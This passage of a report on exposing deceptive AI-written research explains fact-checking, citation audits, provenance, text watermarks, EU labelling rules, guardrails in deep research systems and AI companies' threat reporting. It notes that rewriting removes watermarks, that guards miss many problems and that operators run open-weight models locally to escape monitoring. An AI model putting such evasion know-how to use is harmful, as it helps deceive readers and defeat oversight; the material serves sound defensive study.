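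Misrepresented science often depends on an unstated assumption. *Missci* (2024) and a later extension collect false health claims that cite real studies, and separate what each study found from the faulty step that leads to the claim. One claim, that the drug hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, cited a study in which a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection with an earlier coronavirus in cell cultures. The claim assumes that the two drugs work alike, that the two viruses respond alike and that results in cells carry over to people. Writing these assumptions down shows how weak the argument is.

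AI checkers have had trouble with false claims that misuse real studies. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, found that specialised fact-checking models accepted 37% to 56% of these claims when given passages from the misused studies. Asking general models to name the fallacy didn't help, because they reported one in 85% to 99% of the false claims but also in 78% to 99% of true ones.

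Newer models do better but have a similar weakness. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, gave three models 84 of these false claims. With the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 rejected 75% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 45%. Without the study, the figures were 85% and 77%. The models may have remembered published fact-checks of the claims, and the study's superficial support may have led some of them to the wrong answer. The instructions made an even bigger difference for GPT-5, which rejected only 33% when it had the full study and a short prompt. The test contained no true claims, so it doesn't show how often the models would reject sound science.

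**Comparing the report with other research** is necessary when the cited documents don't contain the missing evidence. For news, *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares an article with related coverage to look for information it omits, and *Latent Causal Void* (2026) also describes the missing fact in words. But real news also omits information, often to simplify a complicated story, so an omission alone is weak evidence that an article is false.

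For a research question, the checker can compare the report's sources with those in a good published review. Suppose a review of later school start times lists 20 studies, of which ten found better attendance and ten did not, and a report cites six of them, all favourable. Six studies chosen at random would all be favourable about 0.5% of the time. Writers do not choose at random, and these six might be the largest or most recent studies, so the low probability shows only that the selection needs an explanation. In a data void there is no such review, and the checker has to do the research from the beginning.

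### Comparing many reports

Comparing many reports can reveal a common plan that no single report would. The Guardian did a simple version of this when it counted repeated phrases in the Hanover reports. Software can do the same with any large collection by splitting each text into short runs of words and counting how many runs two texts share.

Source lists can be compared in the same way. If two reports cite 20 sources each and have 12 in common, they cite 28 different sources between them, and the overlap is 12/28, or 43%. Unusual matches should count for more than common ones. Two reports on poverty may cite the World Bank independently, but if both give the same wrong page number, one has probably copied from the other or both have drawn on the same notes.

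Repeated outlines can also be a sign of a stored plan. Chen and Bao's system rarely repeated its headings unless it kept its outline, so dozens of reports with nearly identical headings are unlikely to come from a system that plans each one separately. They might come from a system with a stored plan, or from people who follow a house style.

Searching for matching words misses texts that make the same point in different words. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes two texts that share almost no words, although both argue that carbon dioxide is good because it feeds plants. In the paper's system, a language model takes a short statement of the message and writes ten imaginary texts that express it. The system then ranks real texts by how close they are in meaning to the imaginary ones.

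On a collection of 2,904 texts, the system scored 0.49 on a scale where 1 means that every matching text ranks above all the others. Ordinary word matching scored 0.08. An analyst could use the system to find candidates but would still have to read them. The system cannot show that texts with the same message have the same author, because many people may sincerely hold the same view.

Most false positives from pattern analysis are likely to come from honest use of templates. The local newspaper could use its plan for the school report to cover 50 towns, and the resulting reports would share an outline, many phrases and several national sources. News agencies, statistical offices and medical journals also repeat fixed wording. Recent studies cited by Desai and colleagues report that AI-generated texts are becoming more alike, so two strangers who use the same model may also produce similar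 reports.

Large collections also contain many coincidences. 10,000 reports form about 50 million pairs, so even if only one unrelated pair in a million looked suspiciously similar, the software would flag about 50 of them. A checker can reduce the problem by first measuring how similar honest reports of the same type and subject are. Showing who produced the reports still requires other evidence, such as the payment records in the Hanover case.

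### Auditing 100 reports

A checker who suspects a collection of reports can test a random sample of the citations instead of all of them. If 20% of the citations are unsupported, ten random checks have about an 89% chance of finding at least one, because the chance that all ten are sound is about 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The sample has to be random because a writer may have taken more care over the citations on the first page.

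If only 5% of the citations were unsupported, ten checks would find one 40% of the time, and the checker would need 44 checks to reach the same 89%. Ten checks also give only a rough estimate of the share of unsupported citations in a report. If two of the ten fail, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 56% (a 95% confidence interval). Ten checks on each of 100 reports give a much better estimate for the whole collection. If 200 of those 1,000 checks failed, the true share would probably lie between 17% and 23%, or in a somewhat wider range if the errors were concentrated in a few reports.

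Six minutes is a reasonable assumption for opening a source, finding the passage and comparing it with the sentence, although a long technical paper could take an hour. In Rao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's deep research system produced about 41 links per report and Google's about 113. At six minutes per link, a complete audit would take about 4 hours for an OpenAI report and 11 hours for a Google report.

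| Audit | Checks per report | Hours for 100 reports | Weeks for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Every link in reports as long as OpenAI's | 41 | 410 | 10 |
| Every link in reports as long as Google's | 113 | 1,130 | 28 |

Checking the random sample would take 50 hours at three minutes per check, or 250 hours at 15 minutes. These hours don't include checking for selective evidence. If a checker needed a full eight-hour day to research each subject afresh, 100 reports on different subjects would take another 800 hours.

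Narayanan Venkit and colleagues paid their human checkers $25 an hour. At that rate, checking the random sample would cost $2,500, about 13 times as much as generating 100 reports at VeriTrace's highest price.

Checkers can save time by having software test every link and citation and then reading the ones it flags. They should also read a random sample of the citations it passed, to learn what it misses. Checking is also easier when many reports rely on the same sources. The Hanover reports cited one study 454 times, and a checker who had read that study carefully could judge each of those citations without opening another document.

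## Records of origin, labels and the duties of AI companies

An auditor who has only the finished report must trace each sentence back to its source. This would be easier if the people and companies behind the text had kept a record of where it came from, which researchers call provenance. Provenance can describe a single claim, a whole file or the organisation that paid for the work, and almost every form of it depends on somebody's cooperation.

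| Measure | What it records | Who must cooperate | False support it can help expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between claims and evidence | The passage behind each claim, and relevant findings that the text omits | Nobody, if the checker has the sources | Unsupported citations, and selective evidence from those sources |
| Published plan and search log | The questions, the pages found and the evidence dropped | The author | All three kinds, if the log is complete |
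| Watermark | That a particular model probably wrote the text | Whoever runs the model | None |
| Signed metadata | Who issued a file, and whether anyone has changed it since | The issuer, and everyone who passes the file on | Invented sources, if real publishers sign their work |
| AI label | That AI generated or altered the text | The publisher | None |
| Foreign-agent registration | Who pays for political work, and how much | The agent | None directly, though it gives readers a reason to look for selective evidence |
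| Guardrails in a research system | Risky requests, plans, sources and reports | Whoever runs the system | Some invented sources and false documents |
| Company threat reports | What users asked a model to do | The AI company | Any kind, if the user's requests reveal it |

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Ordinary citations point to a document or passage, and readers must compare the claim with the source themselves. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this comparison for them when they question a chatbot about a set of scientific papers.

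Before anyone asks a question, a language model lists the claims in each paragraph of the papers, and a similarity search attaches sentences that may support each claim. When a question arrives, one model answers it and another splits the answer into claims. The system then selects the papers' claims that are relevant to the question and matches them with the claims in the answer. The screen shows matched claims in teal and omitted ones in red, and a bar shows the share that the answer covers. The system also flags evidence in the answer that resembles nothing in the papers.

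The red claims are unusual because they make selective evidence visible. If the collection contained the Aldermere council's evaluation, a report that mentioned only Station Road and Mill Lane should leave the town's total traffic in red. But the system can compare an answer only with the documents in its collection, and its lists of claims are incomplete. It recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in medical abstracts, and 62% of the reference claims that an older model had written for a second collection.

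Martin-Boyle and colleagues then tested whether the extra detail changes what people do. They asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. Each participant edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with a standard interface that showed the source text behind a sentence.

| Average result | Standard interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
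| Similarity of the edited text to the AI draft (1 means unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its draft. The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, and those in the other two measures were not. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a crowded interface with about 20 minutes per task left participants little energy for rewriting. The system also took around 90 seconds to answer a new question.

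The result is discouraging, though the similarity measure counts changed words, not whether the changes improved the draft. A participant who corrected one false figure would have improved the draft but barely changed the score. Volunteers who want to finish an edit may also behave differently from a fact-checker looking for faults. The study is better evidence about busy readers than about fact-checkers, and it suggests that a warning can make busy readers warier without getting them to check what they read.

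### If only honest authors publish their records

The main objection to the hopeful view of planning layers was that a deceiver would publish the report and withhold the plan. PaperTrail partly answers this objection by rebuilding the links between a finished text and its sources, so a checker needs no help from the author. But the checker still has to assemble the sources, and the inconvenient evidence may be in a paper that the report never cites. A log of the author's searches could show that the author found that paper and left it out.

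Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports are deceptive and that no deceiver publishes a log. If 30% of the honest authors publish theirs, 630 honest reports have no log. A report without a log then has a 14% chance of being deceptive (100 out of 730), compared with 10% for all reports, so a reader learns very little from the missing log. If 95% of honest authors publish, only 45 honest reports lack a log, and the chance rises to 69%. Publishing logs would therefore protect readers from deceivers only once nearly all honest authors did it. By then, readers would also suspect honest authors who keep their logs private to protect a confidential source.

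Widespread adoption would also give deceivers a reason to publish logs. They could run a system several times and publish only the log that suits them, which would be genuine but misleading. Medicine partly addresses this kind of selective reporting by registering clinical trials, so that researchers lodge their plan before they collect data. An AI company could similarly date and sign a research plan before the search begins, and record how many runs the same account made on the subject. Journalists working on sensitive stories would have good reason to object, and the scheme would not cover anyone who runs a research system on private machines.

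Voluntary logs would still help readers find honest mistakes, but they will probably do little against deliberate deception for years.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model, but nothing from the author. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is the best-known example. At each step, it draws several candidates for the next word according to the model's probabilities. A secret key, combined with the preceding words, gives each candidate a set of random-looking scores. SynthID-Text then compares the candidates in pairs over several rounds, keeping the higher-scoring one each time, and the last one left becomes the next word. Readers notice nothing odd because every candidate was a plausible choice. Somebody with the key can recompute the scores and check whether the words in the text score higher than chance would predict.

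A simplified version with a single round shows where the signal comes from. The key gives every word a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so about half of the words in unmarked text score 1. With the watermark, the model draws two candidates for each word and keeps the one with the higher score. If the two candidates are different words, the one it keeps scores 0 only when both do, which happens a quarter of the time. About 75 words in a 100-word text would then score 1. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in a million tries.

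But the two candidates are often the same word. After "the council of the town of", the model may have only "Aldermere" to offer, and the key has nothing to choose between. If the candidates differ for just one word in five, the expected share of 1s is

0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55.

In 100 words, chance produces 55 or more 1s about 18% of the time, so the detector could not distinguish the signal from chance. In 1,000 words, chance produces 550 or more only about once in a thousand texts. Long reports are therefore easier to identify than short posts, although cited reports contain many names, figures and quotations, which carry little of the signal.

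In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) place the watermark in sentence structure instead of word choice. They found patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to grammatical features, such as the passive voice or the order of clauses. Their method nudges the model towards a secret selection of these features as it writes. The detector runs the text through the model again and measures whether the selected patterns are stronger than usual.

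In a test on two small Google models with 100 prompts, the method detected every marked text. Quality scores from an automated judge fell by 1.3 points on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger, compared with between 7.5 and 11.5 for three older methods. With SynthID-Text, they fell by 2.8 points on the smaller model and 0.2 on the larger, so neither approach is clearly better on this measure.

The detection threshold in these tests is expected to wrongly flag about 2.3% of unmarked texts, so most flags would be wrong if only 1% of texts carried the mark. A stricter threshold would probably remove most of the false alarms while missing few marked texts, because marked texts from the smaller model scored about 15 on average, well above the threshold of 2.

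### What a missing watermark means

Editing weakens every text watermark to some degree. Harel-Canada and Sahai report that their watermark survived changes to individual words, but that rewriting the sentence structure can remove it, with some loss of quality. Rewriting also considerably reduced detection of the older watermarks. Copying preserves the watermark because it is in the words themselves, though a short extract may contain too little of it to detect.

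Models whose output carries no watermark are a larger problem. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and choose whether to watermark its output. A detector also recognises only the watermarks for which it has the key. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text.

A watermark shows only that a model wrote the text, which is also all that the AI-text detectors described earlier can estimate. It could still help an investigator with a large collection of suspicious reports, since it would indicate which company's records to ask for.

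### Signed records that travel with a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for content credentials. A credential contains statements about a file, such as who issued it, which software made it, whether AI was involved and what edits followed. It also contains a short code computed from the content. The issuer signs the credential with a digital certificate. If anyone alters the content afterwards, the code no longer matches, and software can warn the reader.

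A PDF can hold such a credential inside the file. The newspaper could attach one to its school report, giving its own name, the date and the fact that a model drafted the text. But when a reader copies three paragraphs into an email or a web page, the credential is usually not copied with them. This is a bigger problem for text than for photographs, because people quote and paste text all the time.

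A valid signature identifies the signer but doesn't show whether the content is true. The Hanover Institute could have signed all 124 of its reports. Credentials would be more useful against copied or fabricated scholarship. If academic publishers signed every paper, the Burke Institute's copied articles would either show their real source or lack a credential that a real paper should have. A fabricated study would lack one too. As with search logs, a missing credential would be a useful warning sign only after most publishers had joined.

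### What European law requires of text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has made some of these measures compulsory. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out two duties that apply to text. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the systems, must visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have neither duty.

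The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both duties. It gave providers extra time, until 2 December 2026, to mark the output of systems already on the market before August. It did not delay the labelling duty, but that duty does not apply to content that a system generated before 2 August.

The guidelines of the European Commission (2026) interpret "matters of public interest" broadly. The term covers politics, public services, health, the environment and scientific developments that may be a subject of public debate. One of the examples is an AI-generated summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision. Such a summary needs a label unless the newspaper meets two conditions:

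- A person with relevant knowledge has examined the substance of the text, or a responsible editor with the power to change or reject it has exercised real control.
- A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication.

The review has to include fact-checking. A spell-check, an automated review or a quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content does not count. The exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. The public should also be able to find the responsible party's identity and contact details easily.

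The exemption makes sense for the newspaper, whose readers care more about whether an editor checked the report than about which software drafted it, but it also limits what the label can do. A publisher could leave the label off a one-sided report on Aldermere's buses once a fact-checker had confirmed every sentence, because the rule requires a check of the substance but does not expressly require a fair selection of facts. The requirement to identify who is responsible may be more effective against false institutes than the label, at least where an authority can enforce it.

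A report with a small audience can fall outside the labelling rule. The European Commission does not regard a text as published if only specific members of a closed group can read it. A document emailed to a dozen councillors would therefore probably need no label, although this is one of the cases where a planned report might matter most. The same applies to a research report that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. In both cases, the provider must still add the machine-readable mark.

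The guidelines interpret the Act, and their legal status was provisional at first. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, which had to wait for all the translations. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

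### The code of practice and its enforcement

On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a layered approach to marking that includes digitally signed metadata. Several layers make sense for text because a watermark can survive when copying removes the signature. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds that signatories promise to have suitable policies for human review and editorial responsibility, and that media companies can rely on their existing procedures.

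Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way and may receive more requests for information. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Online platforms have lighter duties. The law firm Covington explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a platform that only passes on other people's AI content does not count as a deployer, though the draft encourages it to preserve any marks.

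The Hanover reports show how hard it is to apply the labelling rule from outside. They appeared between 6 and 14 August 2026, just after the duty began. To decide whether they needed labels, a regulator would have to establish whether AI had generated them after 2 August, whether anyone qualified had checked their substance, and whether EU law covered the publisher. The detector results help answer only whether AI generated them. The rule would be even harder to enforce against covert groups, because a regulator has to find a publisher before it can fine it.

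### American rules on media and foreign money

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies with large generative AI systems to place hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that detects them. The marking duty does not cover text, so a written report needs no mark under these provisions. The legislature passed the act in 2024 and later moved its start to 2 August 2026.

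The US Foreign Agents Registration Act, under which Piro filed the Hanover Institute's reports, requires agents to disclose their client, not the technology they use. Registered agents must describe their work, file their contracts and report what they receive and spend. They must also file the material they distribute to the public and add a notice naming the client.

These records do not show whether AI wrote a text or whether its citations are sound. Funding from an Israeli government agency does not make a report wrong, but a careful reader who knows about it can tell which omissions to look for. The law's weakness is that it relies on agents to come forward. Prosecutors can charge those who don't, but only after somebody discovers the connection.

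### Guardrails at each stage of a research system

Disclosure comes after a text exists, but a company that runs a deep research system can also intervene while the system is working. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested a framework with a guard at each of four stages.

Each guard is a language model with its own instructions. The input guard reads the user's request, the plan guard reads the research plan, and the output guard reads the finished report. These three sort any problem by type and severity. They stop the run for the most serious problems, and for lesser ones they rewrite the text and let the run continue. The research guard checks the sources for signs of fraud and rates each one for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. If any guard has low confidence in its verdict, a person decides.

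Huang and colleagues tested the framework on 828 requests, some harmful and others harmless but similarly worded. Across five models from 2024 and 2025, the guards raised the defence success rate, an overall measure of protection against harmful material, by an average of 16.5 percentage points. GPT-5's rate rose from 47.3% to 57.4%. They also added the guards one at a time to a system based on OpenAI's o4-mini.

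| Guards in use | Defence success rate | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| Input | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Input and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| Input, plan and research | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% |

More than half of the improvement came from the input guard. This is consistent with a test that had many openly harmful requests, which are easiest to recognise at the start. A request from someone who intends to deceive may look like any other question about buses or schools. The later guards would then matter more, but they were less reliable. The detection rate for malicious sources ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the model. The output guard missed 41% to 61% of problems. The plan guard was better at finding faulty plans, but with one model it also flagged 58% of the sound ones.

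The guards also check for only some of the relevant faults. The input guard should refuse a request that presents a conspiracy theory as fact, and the plan guard should reject a plan that relies on sources that don't exist. None of their categories covers a plan whose questions are only about the benefits of free buses. Rating sources by authority could even favour a false institute, since documents bearing a prestigious name misled research agents more easily in the MisKnow-Agent tests. When the research guard flags a source, the writing stage still receives it, with the lowest possible rating.

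Current models would probably make better guards. In the same experiments, replacing the o4-mini guard with GPT-5 raised the success rate from 53.7% to 62.5%. But a deceiver who runs an open research system can leave the guards out, however good they are.

### What AI companies can see

The company behind a hosted model can see the user's instructions, which outside checkers cannot. A checker who notices that a report on Aldermere leaves out four roads can only guess why, whereas a request to leave them out would show the company that the omission was deliberate. The company can then ban the account, which counts as a restriction on model access in the 2023 forecast's four stages.

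A case from 2025 shows both the value and the limits of this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign against Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

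The refusal did not stop the operation, but the user's requests led investigators to it. They searched for a hashtag from the status report and found matching posts on several platforms. Most of the posts had drawn almost no response. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than a hundred tactics. OpenAI could confirm some of this from public posts. The only source for the rest is the user, who was reporting to superiors and may have exaggerated.

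Companies can also match their models' output with what appears online. One Russian operation generated posts in batches, and some drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. An outside researcher could not have made this comparison, because they would not have known that the posts came from the same batch.

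When an operation uses AI for a small part of its work, that use can expose the rest of the operation, as when promotional posts led OpenAI to the Burke Institute. The case also shows that only a small part of an operation may pass through one company's systems.

### Open-weight models and partial views

The Chinese user's reports mentioned models that the operators ran locally, including DeepSeek and Qwen. When someone runs an open-weight model on private machines, the developer receives no requests and has no account to ban, and the user can remove any safeguard the developer adds. Social media companies and journalists may still find what the operators publish, but they can't see how the operators used the model.

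Not every group takes this route. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more operations, probably from China, that used ChatGPT. OpenAI could not tell why they had chosen an American model. A fall in the number of banned accounts could therefore mean that fewer people were running influence operations, or that more of them had moved to models that nobody monitors.

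A company that hosts a complete deep research product can see the question, the plan, the searches and the report. If it only supplies the model for somebody else's planning layer, it receives separate requests to summarise a page or draft a section, while the plan stays in the customer's software. The supplier may still notice automation. In the same February report, OpenAI pieced together the workflow of a romance scam that combined manual use of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. But a supplier would find it hard to recognise a misleading selection of evidence from isolated steps that each look like honest research.

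### The case for regular reporting

Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations that AI companies should report on such threats regularly, as social media companies have learned to do. Regular reports would give the public a record of foreign influence activity and give researchers and journalists leads to follow. Other companies could also act on them, as Meta did with OpenAI's information about the Burke Institute.

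Each company selects its own cases, holds evidence that outsiders cannot inspect, and may have a stake in the subject. One of the two operations in OpenAI's June report criticised data centres, which OpenAI needs, and the other had links to accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that neither campaign found much of an audience, but politicians can still use such findings to dismiss real opponents, as DiResta warned after X's announcement about Chinese accounts.

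A fixed format would reduce this problem. In each report, the company could state how many operations it found in the period, how it found them, which texts its models generated and how far those texts spread. OpenAI already provides the last two for many cases. Independent researchers could check a sample of the records under a confidentiality agreement. This would protect ordinary users better than publishing the records more widely.

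Companies could also state in such reports how the operators produced their texts. A company can usually tell a person who types one request at a time from a program that sends hundreds in a regular order. In its accounts of the false institutes and journalists, OpenAI describes what the operators asked for but doesn't say whether a stored plan organised the requests. One sentence on this for each case would provide direct evidence on whether deceivers who rely on hosted models use planning layers. It would have to stay general, because a detailed account of how investigators recognised the pattern would help the next group avoid it.
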